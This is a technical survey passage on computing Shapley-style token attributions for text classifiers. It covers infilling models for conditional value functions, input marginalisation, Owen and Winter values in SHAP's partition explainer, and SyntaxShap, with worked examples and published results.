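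$$\hat v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_S,z_k)$$

With an infilling model for text, the steps are:

1. Choose a coalition and hide every token outside it.
2. Run the infilling model to get the probability of each possible token in one of the gaps, and draw a token according to those probabilities.
3. Write that token into the text and move on to the next gap, until the text is complete.
4. Run the classifier on the complete text and record the score.
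5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are K scores, and average them.
6. Do the same for the next coalition, then combine the averages with Shapley's formula.

For a review of 100 tokens, with 8,000 sampled coalitions and 10 fillings for each, the classifier runs 80,000 times. About half the tokens are absent on average, so the infilling model runs about 4 million times. An explanation with mask tokens needs 8,000 classifier runs and no infilling model.

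Using one filling per coalition cuts both numbers by a factor of ten. Shapley values are linear in v, so random errors in the separate scores tend to cancel across coalitions. For a fixed number of classifier runs, sampling new coalitions reduces the noise more than drawing extra fillings for old ones.

Olsen and colleagues also describe a method that needs no fillings. Because the conditional expectation minimises squared error, an analyst can estimate it by training a second network to predict the original classifier's score from texts with randomly hidden tokens. Training is slow, but afterwards each coalition takes one run of the new network. Unlike the retraining on masked text described earlier, this method still explains the original classifier, because the new network learns to predict that classifier's scores and not the true labels. The new network's errors are hard to see, whereas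 anyone can read a few dozen fillings and judge whether they make sense.

### Gaps that depend on one another

The words that fill the gaps have to be plausible together. Suppose the text is "We landed in San Francisco", the last two words are hidden, and "We landed in" is followed by "San Francisco" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. An analyst who runs the infilling model once and samples each hidden word independently will get "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco" in half the draws.

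Suppose a classifier returns 1 for a real city and 0 for anything else. With correct fillings, every coalition scores 1, so neither word gets credit. With separate fillings, the score is 0.5 when both words are absent and 1 when either is present, because the visible word determines the other. Each word then gets 0.25 only because filling the words separately can produce cities that don't exist.

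Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, avoid this error for two hidden tokens by using the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x_i,x_j\mid \text{rest})=p(x_j\mid \text{rest})\;p(x_i\mid x_j,\text{rest})$$

Filling gaps one after another is therefore correct in principle, as long as each draw takes the earlier draws into account. BERT, the usual infilling model in this research, meets this condition only roughly. It makes its first draw from a text that is about half masks, far more than in its training. Its training also doesn't ensure that filling the left gap first gives the same result as filling the right gap first. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, warn that combining their replacement method with SHAP could make the language model's error grow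 with the number of hidden words.

Some methods save time by always filling a gap with the most likely word. In the two-word test case, they would always fill in "Francisco" when only "San" is visible, so the score for "San" alone would be 1 instead of 0.60. With both words hidden, a word with a frequency of 1% would never be filled in, so that score would be 0. The two words would then get Shapley values of 0.5 each, instead of the correct 0.295 and 0.695.

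In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) used this shortcut for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores on many altered copies of a text. They found that filling all the gaps at once gave similar explanations to filling them one at a time. That is mildly reassuring, but choosing the top word removes most of the variation that could make the two procedures differ.

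### Replacing a single word

The first studies to use language models in this way hid one word at a time. Kim and colleagues call their method input marginalisation. They mask token i, let BERT assign a probability to each candidate w for the gap, and compute

$$a_i=\operatorname{logodds} f(x)-\operatorname{logodds}\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w)$$

where x₋ᵢ is the text without token i. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowered a classifier's probability of a positive review from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. "Not" gave 0.457, but BERT considered "not" improbable there, so it hardly affected the average.

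BERT can propose any of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary as a replacement, but Kim and colleagues kept only candidates with a probability above 0.00001. This left 791 per position on average and barely changed the credits. A sentence of 20 tokens still needs about 16,000 classifier runs. Pham and colleagues later reached the same conclusions using only the ten most likely words at each position, which takes 200 runs for a sentence of that length.

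The formula averages the probabilities and then takes the log-odds, whereas a conditional value function for log-odds would average the log-odds. If two equally likely fillings give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, the formula yields 1.07 and the value function yields 2.30. Input marginalisation and SHAP can therefore assign different credits even when they use the same fillings.

Kim and colleagues tested their rankings on 700 film-review sentences by replacing the highest-ranked words, up to 20% of each sentence, and tracking the classifier's average probability. It fell slightly further with input marginalisation (0.497) than with [PAD] (0.528) or a symbol for unknown words (0.517). But the test replaced words using BERT, as input marginalisation does. When Pham and colleagues repeated the test and added plain deletion to the comparison, the better method was the one that removed words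 the same way the test did. Input marginalisation lowered the probability further than deletion when BERT replaced the words (0.492 against 0.507), but less when the test deleted them (0.473 against 0.424).

Harbecke and Alt developed a similar method at about the same time. They were concerned that a classifier might treat ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would then lower the positive score, and deleting words from a negative review would change nothing. Their method instead samples 100 replacements for each word from BERT and subtracts the classifier's average probability on the resulting texts from its probability on the original.

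In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only the two measures based on these replacements gave "forced" high importance, because some replacements changed the prediction. With "cold" or "old" in its place, the classifier still assigned a high probability to the negative class, but with "warm" or "beautiful" that probability fell below 0.001. The average doesn't show this variation, so Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much the classifier's output depends on the word at that position.

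Across whole datasets, their credits correlated with those from deletion at an average of 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality makes sense, since deletion itself makes sentences ungrammatical. Harbecke and Alt present these numbers as evidence that the explanations differ, and acknowledge that there is no general test of which is better.

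Both methods measure what a word adds when all the others are present, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), so neither computes conditional Shapley values. Shapley's formula gives that comparison a weight of 1/n, or 5% for a text of 20 tokens. In the two-word test case, scored by probability, the comparison gives "San" 0 and "Francisco" 0.40, which leaves more than half of the total of 0.99 unexplained.

One benefit of the restriction is that a word the classifier ignores gets zero credit, because replacing that word alone never changes the score. Full conditional Shapley values don't guarantee this.

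### When the context gives the word away

Pham and colleagues see a basic flaw in hiding one word at a time. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT restores "stepping" with a probability of 0.98, so the average score over replacements is almost the original score. "Stepping" therefore gets almost no credit, however much the classifier relies on it. BERT guessed the hidden word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the problem affects a large share of words.

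They confirmed it by giving the classifier's last layer random weights. The credits for highly predictable words stayed near zero. Over all words in the film reviews, 62% of the credits from input marginalisation changed sign, compared with 71% of those from deletion. Many neutral words are also easy to guess, so the same mechanism may explain a result that Kim and colleagues cite in support of their method. Words that human raters had tagged as neutral received an average credit of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when [PAD] replaced them.

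Full Shapley values reduce the problem, because they also include coalitions in which the neighbouring words that give away the hidden word are absent. In an invented example, a review contains the phrase "a complete waste of time", and a classifier's output depends only on whether "waste" is present. It gives a 0.9 probability of a negative review if the word is there and 0.3 if it isn't. The players are "waste" and "of time", and the rest of the review always stays visible. The infilling model writes "waste" 10% of the time when both players are hidden and 90% of the time when only "waste" is hidden.

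| Players present | Infilling model uses the context | Infilling model ignores the context |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| "of time" | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| "waste" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Credit for "waste"** | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| **Credit for "of time"** | 0.24 | 0 |

When the infilling model uses the context, "waste" loses almost half its credit to a phrase that the classifier doesn't use. Hiding one word at a time would leave "waste" with a credit of 0.06. If several neighbours could each reveal "waste" with certainty, they would share the credit equally with it, so with four such neighbours "waste" would keep a fifth.

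The 0.24 for "of time" is informative for someone who wants to know which parts of a review predict the classifier's verdict, provided that "waste" really does fill that gap in 90% of the relevant texts. A reader who saw only "a complete … of time" would then be right to expect a negative verdict. The same 0.24 is misleading for someone who wants to know which words the classifier uses, because changing "of time" while keeping "waste" would not change the score. The split proposed by Michiels and colleagues would also attribute the whole 0.24 to dependence between the words.

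If the 90% is wrong, the credit is an artefact for both readers. The infilling model may be overconfident, or it may be reproducing this review from its training data. Large language models may well have been trained on public review datasets, which are widely available online. In that case, almost any few visible words could be enough for the model to reproduce the original text, and the credit would spread over words that are uninformative to an ordinary reader.

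### Which texts count as plausible

Even a perfect infilling model is perfect only for a particular collection of texts, and the choice of collection can substantially change the explanation. Kim and colleagues explained the same BERT classifier with two versions of the infilling model. With a general pre-trained BERT as the infilling model, "film" and "movie" received credits of 0.256 and 0.631 in positive reviews. After two rounds of further training the infilling model on film reviews, the credits fell to 0.007 and 0.321. Kim and colleagues consider the second result more accurate because neither word should reveal a reviewer's opinion.

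That judgement relies on what people expect of a sensible classifier. The numbers show only that "film" is predictable in a film review and less so in general text. If the classifier had wrongly learned to treat "film" as praise, the better-trained infilling model could hide the mistake by putting "film" back into the gap.

At least three collections could define what is plausible: the text that trained the infilling model, the examples that trained the classifier, and the texts the classifier meets in use. In the "waste" example, suppose they differ only in how often "waste" fills the gap before "of time":

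| Collection | Share of "waste" before "of time" | Credit for "waste" | Credit for "of time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| general text behind the infilling model | 50% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| reviews that trained the classifier | 90% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| messages about time-tracking software, met in use | 20% | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The classifier's own training examples are the natural choice for training an infilling model when the question is which regularities the classifier had a chance to learn. Texts from deployment are better for predicting how the classifier will treat incomplete information there, and the analyst can train an infilling model on them without labels. Off-the-shelf infilling models use general web text by default, which is seldom what anyone wants to know about.

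Agreement with human judgement isn't enough to choose an infilling model. When Pham and colleagues trained theirs further on film reviews, the overlap between LIME's explanations and the words that people had highlighted barely changed. Repeating an explanation with a second infilling model is a more direct check. The classifier is the same in both runs, so any difference larger than the sampling noise comes from the infilling. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that process human movement, includes two generative models of different strength for this kind of comparison.

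### Large language models as infilling models

A modern language model can fill many gaps in one pass and usually writes better sentences than BERT. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 20 altered versions of each text, keeping the unmasked words exactly as they were. It then fitted a LIME model to a BERT classifier's scores for these versions.

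The prompt steers the fillings, so this design doesn't estimate a conditional expectation. For half the versions, the model is told to choose words that keep the classifier's original label, and for the other half, words that should change it. In the "waste" example, a model that followed these instructions perfectly would produce a negative phrase half the time and a harmless one the other half, whether or not it could see "of time". The average would be 0.6 in both cases, so "of time" would get no credit and "waste" would get 0.3. Steering removes the credit for mere predictability, but the result then measures how easily someone could change the label by rewriting the absent words.

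Mihaila and colleagues compared the rankings with words that people had marked as decisive in 150 texts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.681 for film reviews, 0.627 for hate speech and 0.598 for ungrammatical sentences. The usual SHAP explainer for text scored 0.529, 0.521 and 0.544. These scores measure agreement with people, and an infilling model that captures which words carry sentiment could raise that agreement without revealing more about the classifier. The method also selects words to hide because they already seem important, which a Shapley calculation must not do.

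The 150 explanations took about 58 minutes, or 23 seconds each, because one call produced all 20 versions. At that rate, filling 8,000 coalitions for one text would take 400 calls and more than two and a half hours if the calls ran one after another.

Safety training adds a problem that BERT doesn't have. Mihaila and colleagues also ran LLiMe, a 2025 method that has a language model paraphrase the whole text, and it produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech examples. They suspect that safety filters blocked the paraphrases. A model trained not to write slurs can't sample from texts in which slurs are common, and one that replaces them with milder words would distort the average without any visible failure.

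### Models that supply their own probabilities

A generative model already assigns probabilities to text, so it could serve as its own infilling model. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for one prompt token at a time. Let x be the prompt and r the model's response. The credit for token i is

$$A_i=\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{\sum_w p(w\mid x_{-i})\,p(r\mid x_{-i},w)}$$

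The denominator is the probability of the same response when token i could have been any token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. A next-word model predicts w only from the words before it, but a good replacement also has to fit the words after it. Shilpika and colleagues obtain the weights from Bayes' rule:

$$p(w\mid x_{-i})\;\propto\;p(w\mid x_{<i})\;p(x_{>i}\mid x_{<i},w)$$

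Here x_{<i} and x_{>i} are the parts of the prompt before and after the gap. If the hidden word is "San" in "San Francisco", a candidate gets a high weight only if the model assigns a high probability both to the candidate at that point and to "Francisco" following it.

This removes the mismatch between two models, because the probabilities describe what the explained model itself has learned about text, including any errors. A chat model's probabilities for users' words may be less reliable, since its later training usually concentrates on its replies.

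The score has the same weakness as input marginalisation, and here we can state it exactly. Applying Bayes' rule again turns the credit into

$$A_i=\log\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{-i},r)}{p(x_i\mid x_{-i})}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{p(x_i\mid x_{-i})}$$

A token that the model predicts with 98% probability from the rest of the prompt can therefore receive at most 0.02 credit, even if changing it would completely change the response. Shilpika and colleagues observe that tokens with near-zero credit are mostly in positions where the model assigns high probability to few alternatives, but the bound alone guarantees part of that pattern.

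Negative credits can be informative. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, gave a muddled answer to a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. The prompt began with "Passage:", and the second half of "Passage" had a negative credit, which means the response was more likely on average with other tokens in its place. The model favoured a token that would belong to "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the answer became coherent.

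Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. The method needs the model's probabilities, which limits it mostly to models the analyst can run locally. The number of model runs also grows with the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt token takes 50,000 runs. They suggest keeping only the most likely replacements, as Kim and colleagues did.

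Like input marginalisation, the score compares the full text with the text minus one token, so it isn't a Shapley value and the credits need not add up to any total. Extending it to coalitions would mean either summing over every combination of absent tokens or sampling from them, and two gaps alone have 2.5 billion combinations. The extension would be easier with masked diffusion models, which are trained to fill any set of gaps directly.

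### Whether the extra cost pays

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, considered using BERT to replace words in their own method and decided against it. Their evidence concerns Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of words that almost guarantees the prediction even when the other words change. Anchors ran ten times slower with BERT filling the gaps than with a placeholder, even on short texts, and the explanations were not significantly better. Many of the filled sentences made no sense.

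The evidence cited for the slowdown comes from *A Sea of Words* (2022), an earlier study of Anchors by Lopardo and others. Its experiments ran on ordinary processors and explained simple classifiers that weigh how often each word occurs. Such a classifier takes almost no time to run, so a neural infilling model accounts for most of the running time. The classifier also treats an unknown placeholder as a missing word and does not use grammar, so infilling had little to fix. For a large transformer, the relative slowdown could be smaller and the benefit greater. The complaint about meaningless sentences applies more directly to Shapley explanations, because Anchors hides about half the words, as a Shapley calculation does on average.

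Pham and colleagues tested BERT classifiers and found that the benefit of plausible replacements depends on how many words are missing. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so replacements had little accuracy to restore. In a stricter test, they removed the highest-ranked words from all the training texts and retrained the classifier. Input marginalisation was never significantly better than deletion at finding words whose loss hurt the retrained classifier, and in one of six comparisons it was significantly worse.

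LIME's altered texts lack about half their words, and accuracy on them fell by 16 to 26 points. BERT replacements slightly but consistently improved LIME's rankings in the retraining tests, but they did not bring the explanations closer to the words that people had highlighted. Hase and colleagues found poor accuracy for texts filled in by a second model, which is a further reason for caution, although their comparison put that method at a disadvantage.

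Shapley calculations resemble the LIME case, so infilling can help them more than the single-word results suggest. But none of the published comparisons covered here computes full conditional Shapley values for text with joint fillings, and a modest gain in LIME's rankings is weak evidence that millions of extra model runs are justified. An analyst who only wants to know whether a classifier uses a word can find out with less computation by swapping in a few dozen words from other texts. Infilling is worth the extra computation mainly when the question is what a reader could infer from part of a text, and when the analyst has enough suitable text to train the infilling model and check its output.

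## Grouping tokens: the partition explainer and Owen values

Evaluating fewer coalitions is another way to reduce the computation an explanation needs. SHAP's default explainer for text, the partition explainer, arranges the tokens in nested groups and adds or removes whole groups wherever it can. This saves many model runs, but a token's credit is generally no longer its Shapley value, even with the same masker.

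### Three tokens in two groups

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a value for players in groups in 1977. Whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders of joining, the Owen value keeps only the orders in which the members of each group join one after another, with no outsider in between. If there are m groups, and token i belongs to a group G of g tokens, its Owen value is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(g-|S|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_T\cup S)\bigr]$$

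Here T ranges over all sets of groups that exclude G, and Q_T contains all the tokens of the groups in T. Every other group is therefore either fully present or fully absent, and only the token's own group can be partly present.

Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, compares the two values in a game with three players, two of whom can stand in for each other. A text version is the phrase "great superb movie", with a classifier that returns 1 if the text contains "movie" and at least one of the two adjectives, and 0 otherwise:

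| Token | Shapley value | Owen value, "great superb" grouped | Owen value, "superb movie" grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "superb" | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "movie" | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Without groups, "movie" raises the score from 0 to 1 in four of the six orders, because it only has to come after at least one adjective. If the adjectives form a group, "movie" can no longer come between them. It comes last in half of the remaining orders and first in the other half, so it gets 1/2, and the adjectives share the other 1/2. Fulop finds this more intuitive than the Shapley values, since the two interchangeable features now count as one.

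The last column shows the effect of a less suitable grouping. "Great" can now join only before both other words, when it adds nothing to the score, or after both, when the score is already 1. It therefore gets no credit, although the classifier treats it exactly like "superb". Owen's rule guarantees equal credit to interchangeable tokens only if they belong to the same group. Completeness and the dummy axiom still hold, because both hold for each order individually, whichever orders the grouping allows.

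### Groups inside groups

Owen's definition has one level of groups, but the partition explainer uses a tree in which phrases form clauses and clauses form the text. SHAP's documentation calls the results Owen values. Fulop objects that the results are a special case of Winter values, which Eyal Winter defined in 1989 for nested groups. The Winter value averages over the orders in which the members of each group, at every level, join consecutively.

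The same objection came up during SHAP's development. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.48.0 of June 2025 added Winter values and a new tool, the CoalitionExplainer, which accepts any hierarchy the user specifies. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* labels the partition explainer's results "Binary Winter values", because every group in its tree has two parts. Usage remains mixed, however, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) also uses Owen's name for a formula with several levels. The difference matters when checking a result by hand, because applying Owen's formula only to the clauses of a text will generally give its tokens different credits than the partition explainer does.

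The California demonstration, which explains a model of house prices, also confirms that the tree accounts for the difference from Shapley values. The CoalitionExplainer reproduced the exact Shapley values when given a flat list of features, and the partition explainer's values when given the partition explainer's tree.

### From tree to token credits

For text, SHAP builds the tree from the tokens alone. It starts with single tokens and repeatedly merges two neighbouring groups, using a handwritten score that depends on such things as punctuation and the length of the groups. For the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." this produces the following tree:

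- "What a great movie!"
  - "What a great movie", made of "What a" and "great movie"
  - "!"
- "if you have no taste."
  - "if you have no taste", made of "if you" and "have no taste"
  - "."

The tree follows the punctuation well, but it joins "have" and "no" before it adds "taste", although "no" belongs with "taste" grammatically.

The explainer works down from the top. Suppose it has reached a group with the parts L and R, and let C be the tokens outside the group that are currently present. It already has the scores v(C) and v(C ∪ L ∪ R). It runs the model with only L added and with only R added, and gives L the average of its two contributions:

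$$\tfrac12\,[\,v(C\cup L)-v(C)\,]+\tfrac12\,[\,v(C\cup L\cup R)-v(C\cup R)\,]$$

R gets the rest. The explainer then splits L, once with R absent and once with R present, and averages the two results. It treats R the same way.

Each step down the tree doubles the number of contexts in which the explainer must split a group. In a balanced tree, where every split halves the group, n tokens need 2(n² − 1)/3 model runs in addition to the runs on the full and the empty text. That makes 170 runs for 16 tokens, compared with 65,536 possible coalitions. With four tokens in two pairs, the explainer uses 12 of the 16 coalitions and omits the four that take one token from each pair. In the most unbalanced tree, where every split removes just one token, the explainer needs all 2ⁿ coalitions.

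Quadratic growth in model runs is still too fast for long texts, so the explainer stops at a limit the user can set, 500 runs by default in SHAP's *_partition.py*. A balanced tree would reach that limit at about 27 tokens, and 128 tokens would need almost 11,000 runs. The explainer therefore ranks groups by the size of their effect on the score times their weight, and splits the highest-ranked first. When it reaches the limit, it divides each unsplit group's credit equally among its tokens.

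This last step breaks the dummy axiom, even though the Winter value satisfies it. Suppose a classifier uses only the word "great". If the explainer never splits "great movie", "movie" receives half the credit that belongs to "great". The order in which the explainer splits groups can also hide strong effects. In "brilliant acting, awful script", the two adjectives might move the score by +5 and −5. Because their combined effect is almost zero, the explainer gives the phrase low priority and may leave every word in it with a credit near zero.

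SHAP's *Partition explainer* says that sharing leftover group credit equally makes sense for text, where a continuous stretch of words can reasonably be credited together, but may be undesirable for tables. It also says that SHAP's exact, permutation and partition explainers all agree when the budget is unlimited. This is true only if they all use the same tree. A larger budget removes the equal sharing, but the credits then approach the Winter values for that tree, which may still differ from the Shapley values.

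### "What a great movie! if you have no taste."

A Chinese programmer's blog post, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* (roughly, "How SHAP's PartitionExplainer works, with debugging notes on the official demo"), records every model run behind one explanation of this sentence. The model is the DistilBERT classifier from SHAP's sentiment demonstration, with one [MASK] for each absent token. Converted to log-odds of a positive review, the scores for the first split are:

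| Tokens present | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | −0.691 |
| "What a great movie!" | 8.448 |
| "if you have no taste." | −3.029 |
| both clauses | 8.777 |

The first clause adds 9.14 when it joins first and 11.81 when it joins second, so its credit is 10.47. The second clause lowers the score by 2.34 when it joins first and raises it by 0.33 when it joins second, so its credit is −1.00. The credits add up to 9.47, the difference between the scores for the full and the fully masked sentence.

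To a human reader, the second clause turns the praise into an insult. But adding "if you have no taste." to the praise slightly increased DistilBERT's confidence that the review was positive. The clause's credit of −1.00 is negative only because of the other context, in which the clause follows five mask tokens, so it is not evidence that the model partly detected the insult.

The explainer then divided the clauses' credits among the tokens:

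| Tokens | Credit for each token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "What", "a" | 1.22 | 2.44 |
| "great", "movie" | 3.89 | 7.79 |
| "!" | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "if", "you", "have", "no", "taste", "." | −0.17 | −1.00 |

"Great" and "movie" have identical credits because the explainer ran out of budget before it masked one without the other. It had only a total for the pair, so it gave each word half. The table would look the same even if the model relied almost entirely on "great". The explainer also never split the second clause, so "no", "taste" and the full stop each received a sixth of −1.00.

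The credits for "What" and "a" are misleading in a less obvious way. The explainer separated "What a" from "great movie" in only some contexts. We can calculate from the recorded scores that 3.78 of the 10.23 credited to "What a great movie" was still unsplit when the run ended. The explainer divided this equally among the four words, giving each 0.95. More than three quarters of the credit for "What" therefore came from the equal-sharing rule rather than from any measured effect of "What a".

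The explainer also repeated work, and its 48 model runs covered only 14 different texts. DistilBERT adds a special token at each end of a text, and the tree includes both as players, although masking them leaves the model's input unchanged. Splitting them off at the top of the tree creates four copies of every later context. The blog post suggests storing the results to avoid the repeats. Splitting this tree completely would take 494 model runs with the repeats, just within a budget of 500, but only 122 without them.

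SHAP's code also offers a setting that needs fewer model runs because it splits each group only with its sibling present. This takes two runs per group, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the text. The two contributions generally don't add up to the group's total, and the explainer spreads the difference equally over all the group's tokens. For the two clauses, this would give 10.59 and −1.13 instead of 10.47 and −1.00. The change is small here, but the setting relies on equal sharing even when many more runs are allowed.

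Longer texts show the same pattern with the standard settings. In SHAP's sentiment demonstration, one review contains the words "it is to good TV sci-fi as Babylon 5 is to Star Trek". The explainer gave "it is to good" a total of 1.45 in log-odds, or 0.36 per word. A later "good" stood alone and received 1.42. Comparing 0.36 with 1.42 would wrongly suggest that the model responded much less to the first "good", when the explainer had not scored it separately from the three words before it.

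The output scale can change which groups remain whole, because the explainer ranks groups by their effect on the score. In the demonstration's other review, "interesting" and "by" were split and received credits of 0.115 and 0.076 when the score was a probability. With log-odds, they stayed together and each received half of 1.28. SHAP's text plot marks such groups by printing the total and the number of tokens, but the underlying list of values contains only the equal shares. Averaging a word's credits over many reviews therefore mixes measured effects with these shares.

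### Whether grouping accounts for correlation

SHAP's documentation also presents grouping as a way to handle correlated features. If the tree puts those features in one group, their correlations are "accounted for" in the sense that the group's total credit doesn't depend on how the model behaves when only part of the group is masked.

The claim about the total is correct because the formula for L uses only coalitions that contain all of L or none of it. For example, one of the two classifiers detects "Francisco" by its first piece, "Franc", and the other by its second, "isco". If the two pieces form a group and other texts supply the replacements, the group's total is 0.99 for both classifiers, and only the division of that total between the pieces differs.

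Grouping can also make credits less sensitive to the tokenizer. Splitting "Francisco" into two tokens lowered the conditional credit for "San" from 0.295 to 0.197. If the tree joins the two pieces first, "San" shares credit with one group instead of two separate tokens, and again gets 0.295.

However, grouping can't correct the scores for masked text, because it leaves the value function unchanged. The explainer still masks other groups while it measures one, so the score of −3.029 for "if you have no taste." depends on how DistilBERT handles five mask tokens in front of a clause. The problem affects even a group that covers the whole text. In the two-word test case with [MASK], "San Francisco" has a total credit of 0.7 because the classifier returns an arbitrary 0.3 for the masked text.

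The documentation's claim also assumes that correlated features are in the same group. For tables, SHAP can build the tree from correlations measured in the data. For text, it uses adjacency and punctuation, and sometimes splits a single expression. In the sentiment demonstration, it split "I love sci-fi and" into "I love sci" and "-fi and". The explainer therefore scored texts with half of "sci-fi" masked, which is the kind of break that grouping should prevent.

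Words in different groups also predict one another. A review that calls the acting "dreadful" in one sentence is more likely to call the plot "dull" in the next. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studies values for grouped features under both conditional and interventional value functions, with groups based on mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. Its setting suggests a stricter test for the word "accounted", which is whether the groups are independent of one another. If they were, the two value functions would agree on each group's total, as they do for independent tokens. Grouping tokens by punctuation can't guarantee this independence, and the sentences of a review rarely have it.

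There is some evidence from tabular data that trees help in practice. Fulop used a model that Slack and others had built to deceive KernelSHAP. The model predicts reoffending purely from race. KernelSHAP's explanations hid the role of race, while the partition explainer's revealed it but also gave substantial credit to irrelevant features. Fulop attributes the improvement to masked inputs that stay closer to real data, and warns that other attacks might still succeed.

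Fulop also found that Winter values were close to exact Shapley values for an eight-feature model of Californian house prices. According to SHAP's documentation, the two are equal for linear models. The California demonstration suggests they are close because the explainer measures each feature with all others masked and with all others present, and these two measurements "bound the feature's attribution". They don't always bound it, though. For example, in "great superb movie", "great" adds nothing in either case, yet its Shapley value is 1/6 because it adds 1 when only "movie" is present. Language has many such combinations, so a close match on house prices is weak evidence of a close match on text.

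### Coalitions from a grammatical tree

A parser could supply a tree that reflects grammar better than punctuation does. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, use a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies. In "dogs chase small cats", the verb "chase" is at the top, "dogs" and "cats" are on the second level, and "small" is on the third. A coalition is allowed only if it consists of all the words above some level plus any selection of words from that level. This leaves six coalitions out of 16:

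- the empty coalition
- "chase"
- "chase" with "dogs", with "cats", or with both
- all four words

SyntaxShap computes a word's credit by averaging its contribution equally over the allowed coalitions from higher levels and those from its own level that lack the word. It adds "small" to five coalitions and "cats" to three, but it adds "chase" only to the empty one, so the verb's credit is the score for "chase" alone minus the score for no words. The method also scores some texts that are not allowed coalitions, such as "small" alone.

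Suppose a model returns 1 if "chase" and "cats" are both present and 0 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/2. SyntaxShap gives "chase" 0, because the verb has no effect alone, and gives "cats" 2/3. These values add up to 2/3, although the score rises by 1 when both words are present. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks completeness and connect this to the fact that adding words can lower a language model's score. But Shapley values are complete for any scores, so SyntaxShap's averaging rule causes the shortfall.

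The rule also ignores some of the grammar. It depends on a word's level but not on its branch, so "small" would join the same coalitions if it modified "dogs" instead of "cats". The partition explainer's tree, by contrast, keeps neighbouring words together but ignores their grammatical roles.

Amara and colleagues tested the methods on the next-word predictions of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger generative model. They kept the half of each sentence's words that a method ranked highest, and measured how much probability the ten likeliest next tokens lost in total. A good ranking should keep the loss low. For a collection of general statements, such as what a studio executive does, the losses were:

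| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| random ranking | 0.711 | 0.572 |
| SHAP's partition explainer | 0.708 | 0.546 |
| sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.283 |
| removing one word at a time | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |
| SyntaxShap, with more weight for higher levels | 0.674 | 0.429 |

The partition explainer did hardly better than chance on either model. On the other two collections, it was slightly worse than chance for Mistral 7B. This is a poor result for SHAP's default method for text, but the tree's choice of coalitions may not be the only cause, because the partition explainer came from SHAP's library and the sampled Shapley values came from another.

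The benefit of using a syntax tree is also uncertain. SyntaxShap had the lowest loss for Mistral 7B, but for GPT-2 both of the simpler methods that don't use a tree beat it. Sampled Shapley values did very well on GPT-2 but worse than random on Mistral 7B, so this test may not measure the quality of a ranking well for the larger model.

Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences where Mistral 7B ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. The researchers interpret this as a gap between the model's reasoning and human expectations. The averaging rule could also contribute, because it uses different sets of contexts for words on different levels. Computing ordinary Shapley values with the same masking would help separate the two explanations.

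The method also handles only one sentence at a time, and a parsing error changes the coalitions. Amara and colleagues recommend it only for English sentences with fairly simple grammar.

### Groups that depend on the model

A tree can also be built from the model being explained. SyntaxShap's comparison describes the partition explainer as based on HEDGE, a 2020 method that groups words by how strongly they interact in the model. But SHAP builds its text tree without measuring these interactions, so the poor results above are not evidence against how HEDGE groups words.

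Zhou and colleagues develop a model-based tree for images. They argue that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on the groups, and they criticise both the rectangular grid in SHAP's library and a common method that groups pixels by colour and position. Their method, O-Shap, first finds regions with clear edges, then merges neighbouring regions that get similar scores from the model when everything else is masked.

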